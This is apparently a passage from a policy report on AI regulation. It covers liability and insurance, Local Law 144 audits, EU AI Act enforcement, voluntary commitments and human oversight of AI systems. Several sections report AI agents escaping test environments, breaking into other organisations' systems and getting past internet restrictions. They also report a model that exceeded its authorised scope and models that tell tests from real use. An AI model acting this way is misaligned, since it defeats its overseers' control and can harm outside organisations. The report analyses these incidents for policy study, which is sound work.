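With these numbers, the company would need at least $60 billion in assets before the measure paid for itself. Even with unlimited assets, the measure might not pay for itself if victims had trouble proving that the AI caused their losses. If they won only half their cases, it would save the company $250 million, which is less than it costs. Lawsuits would also be impossible after an accident that killed everyone.

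Compulsory insurance can correct part of this problem. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion, a fair premium (ignoring the insurer's costs and profit) would be $1 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it. The company would then spend $300 million on safety to save $500 million on insurance. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company before setting the premium.

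Finding an insurer who would sell that much cover would be difficult. The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since 1957. Each reactor site needs roughly $500 million of private cover, and all the operators share losses above that, up to a total of about $16 billion, where their liability ends. If cover and liability for AI both stopped at $16 billion, the measure in the example would save the developer only $80 million a year, and the developer would again decline to buy it.

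| Arrangement | What the measure saves the company per year | Does it pay $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, $10 billion in assets | $50 million | No |
| Liability, assets cover all damage | $500 million | Yes |
| Liability, assets cover all damage, victims win half of their cases | $250 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance for all damage | $500 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, with liability capped at $16 billion | $80 million | No |

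Insurers also need to estimate the probability of harm. They can do this for car crashes because there are millions of them, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to help them tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one. If an insurer cannot tell how much a precaution helps, it cannot offer a fair discount, and the developer loses its reason to take it. Liability and insurance therefore look most useful for frequent, moderate harms, such as wrongly refused loans or bad medical advice, and least useful for the disasters that worry supporters of a development ban.

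### The case for regulating instead of banning

Supporters of regulation argue that it preserves more of AI's benefits than a ban would, because a regulator can tighten one rule without stopping everything else. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later rules without halting the development of a technology that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

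Regulation also creates much of what a government would need to enforce a ban. To limit training, a government must know who trains large models and employ people who can inspect them. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with Illinois before developing or operating a frontier model there, New York will have a specialised office, and audits should train outside inspectors. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the energy secretary to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and options for preventing superintelligence if it began to seem likely, potentially including nationalisation. A country that started with regulation would be better prepared to impose a ban than one that had spent five years debating a ban without developing this capacity.

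Advocates of a ban reply that nobody can set suitable conditions for a danger that can't be tested for. An engineer can check that a bridge holds 40 tonnes by driving that load across it, but to license a superintelligence, officials would need a test that shows how it will behave once it can resist correction. A misaligned system might behave well until then. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. SB 53 arguably supports the advocates' argument, since the legislature left developers to define the thresholds for danger themselves.

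This objection is strong against laws that permit release when the evidence is missing, but much weaker against an approval system that refuses permission until a convincing test exists. For superintelligence, such a system would amount to a conditional ban, though officials could still license less capable models that they know how to test. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what should happen while no convincing test exists, and about whether officials under commercial and political pressure would keep refusing permission.

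Regulators can also impose some conditions without predicting a model's behaviour. They could require developers to isolate a model from the internet during training, limit which passwords it can access and keep a tested way to shut it down. These precautions would help against today's agents. They become less useful as systems get better at defeating them, and there is no agreed way to tell in advance when a model will be able to.

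## What compliance and enforcement have shown so far

Most AI laws are too new to have much of a record. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, has a longer one. It took effect in July 2023, and several groups have since checked whether employers follow it and whether the city enforces it.

### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen applicants for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below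 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that had vacancies in New York at the time, only 14 had published an audit.

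Nobody can tell whether this is mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two firms use the same software to score applicants and decide whom to interview. The firm that gives the score the most weight needs an audit, but the one that says the score counts only as much as work experience does not. Employers make this judgment themselves, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

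Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". A missing audit may mean that the employer is breaking the law, that it is exempt or that it has no such tool. Both reach and compliance in the formula from the first section are therefore unknown. Under the definition, an employer can also escape regulation by claiming that people play a large enough part in the decision, and nobody checks how large that part is.

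Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail that standard. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client with a bad ratio to risk the fine.

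*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search, which found 116 audits covering only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Many of these audits were also incomplete, because applicants often do not state their race or sex. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so that the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.84. If another 40 women did not state their sex and 10 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.74.

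The city did little to correct any of this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had arranged for technical help from another city office but did not use it consistently.

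Better staff work could fix the weak reviews and the misrouted calls. It would do less about employers' discretion, because inspectors learn nothing from published audits about a company that publishes none. Limiting that discretion requires a different law. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and the state's draft rules would require a notice whenever AI influences the decision. An Illinois employer therefore gains much less by claiming that the score was only one factor. But an applicant or official must still show that the AI had a discriminatory effect, which is difficult without the employer's data.

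New York's department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. The new funding can hardly explain the settlement, which the city announced only six days after it announced the new division. A determined commissioner probably mattered more, as did the type of violation, which leaves traces in payment records.

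### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that most resembles New York's law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the duties for high-risk uses, which include ranking job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. The imaginary law in the first section prevented 37,800 wrongful refusals of benefits a year, so delaying it by 16 months would allow about 50,000 more of them.

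Member states are also late in appointing national authorities, which each had to do by August 2025. In early November 2026 six countries had none and ten had made only provisional choices, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). By 2 December only Austria, Belgium and Croatia had none, but UA.News reports that eleven other countries' appointments were temporary, which left more than half of the 27 members without a permanent regulator.

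When rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes began to apply in August 2026, Denmark was among the countries without an authority. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) points out that this left Danes with no national body to complain to. Appointing a regulator requires no knowledge of how AI works, so the technology cannot explain this failure. The Commission has sent letters urging governments to act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wants it to start formal proceedings against them.

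The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Later that month, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One group went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and asked about their models' security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

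In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the absence of a fine is not yet evidence of weak enforcement.

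### Voluntary commitments

In 2026, some companies restrained themselves without waiting for a legislature or regulator to act, but events that year also showed how easily companies can reverse such decisions.

In a new version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with a ban in a single country, a less careful rival may take the lead if one company pauses. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so Anthropic dropped the promise for the situation where it would have mattered most. To its credit, it made the change openly and added published roadmaps and risk reports. A law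 that bound every competitor would weaken the argument for continuing, at least within one country.

OpenAI has stopped some of its work in response to safety problems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any operation in which they use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its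 authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The shelved release is probably the best evidence for self-restraint. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and dropped a planned product before customers could use it. It acted much faster than the Commission, which was still asking questions in November. But both pauses followed incidents that OpenAI's precautions had failed to prevent. The company decided what to pause and for how long, and will judge when its new safeguards are good enough to resume. The second incident came about three weeks after the largest run restarted. That does not prove the restart was premature, but nobody outside the company had the authority to delay it.

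An agreement among competitors could reduce the fear of falling behind. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

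The accord gives journalists and investors a common standard for judging six rival companies, and outside auditors may find things a company has overlooked. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, so the incentives resemble those in the treaty example, where states that expect others to cheat do better by cheating too. The accord also does not bind developers that never signed it. Voluntary commitments have the main weakness of Local Law 144 in a more extreme form, because each company decides whether it has any duty at all.

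### Whether the law can keep up

Critics of regulation often argue that technology moves faster than law, and the AI Act is a good example. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its duties for high-risk systems will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

Colorado's legislature passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then delayed it. The National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the federal Justice Department joined its side, and a judge suspended enforcement after the state's attorney general agreed to a halt. In May the governor signed a more limited replacement, before anyone had enforced the original.

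Laws can also fit badly with problems that arise after they are written. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Act does not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it happened during a test and the Act excludes testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment. A court may have to decide, and until then developers will not know exactly what the Act requires of them.

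But lawmaking is sometimes quick. The EU's ban on nudification tools applied less than a year after the Grok scandal. Much of the delay in Colorado and the EU came from decisions to postpone laws that legislators had already passed, so it reflects politics more than a limit on how fast law can move. Some delay is unavoidable, because legislators must notice a danger before they can write a rule about it, and officials must then work out how to enforce it. The Commission's rules for investigating and fining model providers were still a draft in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This delay matters little for a harm that continues for decades, but it could matter enormously for one that arrives within months of the capability that causes it.

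### Information that companies control

Regulators need information that only companies have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) illustrates this with Local Law 144. The city's rules leave it largely to auditors to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their software, so an auditor hired by the employer usually cannot see the vendor's code or training data. Regulators face a similar problem with frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that signatories of a November open letter to EU leaders warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

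The Comptroller's findings partly answer this objection. His staff found at least 17 potential problems in public documents that the city had already reviewed, so the city had more information than it used. Regulators can also get better information. The Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and it can test general-purpose models itself, though 36 people cannot test many of them thoroughly.

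An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' incentives strongly affect what they report. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this arrangement with one in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked by others. Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors, so it may repeat Gujarat's mistake even though a remedy is known.

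This remedy works for pollution because someone else can accurately measure emissions from the same chimney. It would also work for hiring software, because a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratio. It is less useful for a frontier model that its own developer doesn't fully understand. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, honest auditors with complete access might still miss a dangerous tendency, and a larger budget would only partly help.

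### Industry influence

Large companies can afford to lobby for rules that suit them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool, and that definition lets employers exempt themselves. The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties amid pressure from business and lobby groups, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. In Colorado, a developer helped stop a law in court before it applied.

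Not all of these cases show capture, in which a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Companies sometimes object to a rule because it is unworkable. For example, the EU's high-risk duties depend on technical standards that were late, and it is hard to comply with a requirement before its details are written. A change suggests capture more strongly when it reduces companies' obligations without solving the problem they complained about. The New York definition seems closer to this, because employers still found the law's scope confusing after the city had narrowed it.

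Regulation can also help large firms without any lobbying, since they can spread the cost of lawyers over more customers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, where regulators were most active.

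Exempting small firms, as California does with its revenue threshold, can limit this advantage. Lobbying is probably unavoidable wherever government decisions affect profits. It would affect bans too, since companies could seek exceptions or a narrower definition of superintelligence. Voluntary commitments don't avoid corporate influence either, because companies write them.

### The cost to useful work

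The final objection is that compliance discourages useful work. The best measurements come from studies of the GDPR, which regulates personal data and has been in force much longer than any comparable AI law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimates that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave and that new arrivals fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing company and finds that European firms reduced the data they stored by 26 per cent compared with similar American firms. The effect was like that of a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

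These losses are large, but the studies measure privacy's benefits poorly or not at all. One of the lawmakers' aims was for companies to store less personal data. Some of the apps that left may have been useful, but others may have collected data their users would have preferred to keep private. The new apps that were never released are a more serious concern, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

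Predictions about the AI Act deserve more caution than these measurements. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, claimed in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who had worked on the cost study behind this claim, replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had misused the study's figures. The highest estimate of extra cost applied only to high-risk systems made by companies that did not already follow similar practices. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk.

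No one can settle this dispute with data until companies have to follow the high-risk duties. In one small example of deterrence from the New York study, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether that was a loss depends on whether the software treated applicants better than the recruiters who did the work instead, and Local Law 144 doesn't require bias audits of recruiters.

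## Why human involvement is proposed as a safeguard

Regulators cannot watch every decision an AI system makes, so many laws leave that task to people inside the organisations that use it. Human involvement more broadly can range from a clerk clicking "approve" to a parliament voting on whether to allow a technology, and the reasons for it also vary.

### Forms of involvement in one warehouse

A parcel warehouse might use software that reads data from workers' hand scanners and decides each week who gets a formal warning for working too slowly. Three warnings would lead to dismissal.

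With a human in the loop, the software only proposes warnings, and a manager has to approve each one. With a human on the loop, the software issues the warnings itself, while the manager monitors them and can cancel any that look wrong. A human in command decides whether to use the software and what for. For example, the company's director might let it suggest who needs training but never let it issue warnings, or might refuse to use it at all.

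Public participation gives a say to the workers, who, unlike any of these people, have to live with the warnings. They might ask why the company wants software that finds slow people rather than badly placed shelves. In Germany, an employer normally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that monitors their performance. On a national scale, public participation could mean that voters and their representatives decide whether anyone may build superintelligence.

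The labels are not standard, so it is safer to ask what the person involved can do than to rely on the label. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in command" for a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial. By the definitions used here, that researcher is in the loop.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. Suppose the warehouse manager goes on holiday for two weeks without a replacement. If no warnings go out, the manager was in the loop, and if all of them go out, the manager was on the loop.

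Small design choices can determine whether a system needs a person's approval or only gives them a chance to object. "Send the warning when the manager agrees" and "send the warning unless the manager objects within an hour" look similar, and a well-known scale of automation puts them on neighbouring levels. But if the manager is too busy to answer, the first rule blocks every warning and the second lets every warning through. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even when the manager signs without reading, so a person can be in the loop without exercising any judgment.

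People who act as switches can also intervene at different times. The manager could cancel a warning before it goes out, or review last month's warnings and adjust the software so that it stops penalising people who handle heavy parcels. The manager could also set limits in advance, such as a rule that nobody gets a warning in their first week back from sick leave. Only cancelling rescues a worker from a wrong warning today, but setting limits in advance works even when decisions are too fast for anyone to follow. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, where nobody can correct the brakes in time but someone can adjust their sensitivity beforehand. They expect advance limits to remain workable for AI agents whose speed and scale defeat other kinds of oversight.

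The same person may both approve an AI system's individual decisions and decide whether to shut the system down, which creates a conflict of interest. A manager who has approved 500 warnings has a reason not to discover that the software behind them was faulty. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions, and showing the manager where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They acknowledge that neither measure removes the conflict.

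### The arguments and the risks they address

The most common argument is that people catch errors. For example, scanner data may show that a worker slowed down on Tuesday, but the manager knows that a conveyor belt broke that day. This argument mainly addresses mistakes and unfair decisions, though it can also apply to loss of control if an operator notices an agent doing something strange and can stop it. It is weak against deliberate misuse, because the person in the loop is often the one misusing the system. Someone making fake nudes of a classmate will approve each picture. Human review helps against misuse only when the reviewer is somebody else, such as an employee of the provider who examines suspicious accounts.

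Another argument is that someone should be responsible, and software cannot be dismissed or taken to court. If a manager signs each warning, the worker knows whom to hold to account, and the manager has a reason to be careful. This addresses both mistakes and misuse by the organisation. For example, an employer that used the software to get rid of union members would find it harder to blame the algorithm if a manager had signed every warning. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) add in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people are more likely to trust a system if they know a human is involved. Greater trust is a benefit only if the human makes the system more trustworthy.

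This argument is weaker than it looks because the manager may have 30 seconds for each warning and no way to see how the software reached it. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe research on the "moral crumple zone", in which the person in the loop absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The law can also hold a company responsible for its software's decisions without anyone signing them. The argument therefore supports putting a named person with real power in charge of the system more than requiring a signature on every decision.

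Human involvement also lets people contest decisions. A worker may be the only one who knows that her scanner's battery was failing, and she needs someone who will listen and can change the decision. Appeals help correct mistakes, especially unfair decisions that look normal in the data. They do little about errors in people's favour, which few people appeal against, and they don't help anyone who doesn't know they could complain. Some supporters would want a human hearing even if it corrected no errors, because they consider it part of treating people with respect.

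Only the argument about skills and authority addresses erosion. Managers who still assess people's work can notice when the software gets worse, and could run the warehouse without it. Approving the software's decisions may not be enough to preserve these abilities. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician's own idea of a dangerous case comes partly from the system. The clinician can still override an alert, but is no longer a fully independent check. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this sort of problem an irony of automation, because automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. An employer could reduce the problem by having managers judge some cases before they see the software's answer.

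Finally, supporters think a machine should not take irreversible actions without human consent. An AI agent might sort a company's files by itself but have to ask before deleting the only copy of one. Killing someone is the extreme case, which is why human control is so prominent in debates about weapons. Requiring consent is meant to prevent permanent mistakes and to limit the harm from loss of control, since an agent that needs permission for every irreversible step has fewer chances to do lasting damage, provided it cannot bypass the requirement.

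But if a company's experiment endangers everyone, one of its engineers cannot consent on everyone's behalf. In such cases, the argument from consent implies that the public should take part in the decision. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, calls for strong public support.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

Reviewers who catch errors also make some. They may cancel a warning that was justified or approve a loan that the software was right to refuse. Whether review improves accuracy overall depends on three numbers:

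- **e** is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong
- **c** is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects
- **f** is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns

For yes-or-no decisions, where overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one,

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the warehouse software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The manager corrects 200 of the 500 errors, or 40 per cent, which leaves 300. If the manager also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, that adds 285 new errors, and the error rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.85 per cent. If the manager overturns only 1 per cent of the correct decisions, that adds 95 new errors, and the error rate falls to 3.95 per cent.

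Review improves accuracy only if the errors it corrects outnumber the errors it creates, so ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is

f < c × e / (1 − e)

Employers can test whether human review makes decisions more accurate by thoroughly investigating a sample of the decisions that the reviewer overturned. If the reviewer was wrong in more than half of them, the review is probably making decisions less accurate.

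The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a correct decision. In the table, the reviewer always corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Highest f at which review does no harm | Error rate after review if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 3.95% |
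| 1% | 0.4% | 1.59% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.06% |

The same reviewer is useful when the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time but does harm once the software's error rate falls below about 2.4 per cent. When the software is wrong once in a thousand decisions, this reviewer raises the error rate more than tenfold.

The table may overstate how much reviewers help, because it assumes that they stay equally alert. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. If c fell to 20 per cent when the software was wrong 1 per cent of the time, the highest harmless f would fall to 0.2 per cent. The real values of c and f vary by task, so only measurement can show whether a particular reviewer helps.

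Human review can reduce errors more easily if the reviewer sees only the cases the software marks as doubtful. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of its 10,000 decisions, and marks 1,000 cases as doubtful, which contain 50 of those errors. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the errors they see, and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct decisions, would correct 20 errors and create about 10 in the doubtful cases, so the total would fall from 100 to about 90. If the same reviewer checked all 10,000 decisions, the total would rise to 159. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a similar arrangement for reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials, where the software handles routine reports and passes the difficult ones to a person.

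Appeals sort cases in a similar way, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Suppose 100 workers each get a warning, 10 of them wrongly, and appeals come from 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. Almost a third of the contested warnings are wrong, compared with a tenth of all warnings. A reviewer who corrected 40 per cent of the wrong warnings under appeal could cancel almost 18 per cent of the justified ones under appeal without reducing overall accuracy.

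Human review can also be worthwhile when it reduces accuracy, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose the software issues 400 warnings, of which 100 are wrong, and the manager cancels 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the justified ones. The manager has made 20 more mistakes than corrections. But if an undeserved warning is ten times as bad as a missed one, cancelling 40 undeserved warnings does as much good as preventing 400 missed ones, and the manager caused only 60. A company could reasonably keep this manager involved even though the software alone would be right more often.

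### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal would clearly qualify, and a warning that counts towards dismissal might. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore involve a human before or after the decision.

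Baum and Laux think the wording is weak because it depends on whether a person took part, not on whether their involvement was useful. A manager who approves every warning unread could seem to satisfy it. In practice the rule is somewhat stricter than its wording. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that token involvement does not count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve a result that software has effectively decided.

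The rule may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised a European Commission proposal to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own. Until the talks finish, the existing Article 22 applies in the EU. *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has already replaced its version with four new articles.

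The AI Act takes a different approach, because it regulates what the overseer must be able to do. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
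- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

Baum and Laux describe this as a duty to provide a good switch, and argue that it may protect people better than the gate in Article 22. That is plausible for most high-risk systems, although Article 14 also contains a gate. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4 per cent. But requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, almost 10 per cent are rejected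 overall. National or EU lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities from the second check where they consider it disproportionate.

A provider can build a stop button into a system, but only the deployer can give someone the time and authority to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, so the warehouse's staff would know about the software in advance, though the article would not give them a vote on it.

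These duties do not apply to employment systems until December 2027, and they will be difficult to enforce. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system, but an inspector can mostly see only whether a company followed procedures. The warehouse could show that it had appointed a manager and sent them on a course, even if the manager could not recognise a bad warning. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output, whereas New York's hiring law has no such test.

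Laws elsewhere also require a human decision. The legal scholar Talia Gillis, in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, cites a Canadian directive under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and a Washington State law that requires meaningful human review of some uses of face recognition. She criticizes these laws for making a person the decision-maker but testing only the software for bias. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that older workers are slower. If the software ignores age, the manager may lower older workers' scores to compensate. Gillis and her co-authors showed in a formal model that removing a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase the gap between groups when the person using it is biased. Regulators would have to test the manager and the software together to detect this. Gillis, writing about an early draft of the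 AI Act, considers it an open question whether requiring human discretion achieves its purpose.

### Designing AI to leave people in charge

All of these laws add a person to a system that could mostly run without one. Some of the strongest supporters of human involvement think the design should start with the person instead. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers wrongly assume a machine can gain control only if a person loses it. A modern camera combines a lot of automation with a lot of human control. It sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the subject, sees a preview and can retake the picture. The equivalent in the warehouse might be software that shows workers where they lose time and lets them try a different route. Using the system this way demands less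 vigilance than guarding against its mistakes.

Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) makes a similar case by reversing the usual phrase, "human in the loop". Russ Altman, an associate director of the institute, says that humans should be in control by default, with autonomous systems used only rarely and under special circumstances. A doctor with a useful AI assistant, for example, would be a better default than a machine that makes the diagnosis. He also wants communities to help set expectations for AI systems and monitor them. But he expected his colleagues to disagree about whether "human-centred" could be turned into principles clear enough for engineers to follow. The approach also sacrifices performance where an autonomous system would do better than a person with an assistant, and that loss grows as systems improve.

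In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to the most advanced AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Their methods of control include audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs like household circuit breakers, so people would not have to approve every action. They also expect companies to want control, because a system that keeps making expensive mistakes is bad for business. For example, they point out that the relatively cautious self-driving car company Waymo is still in business, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents.

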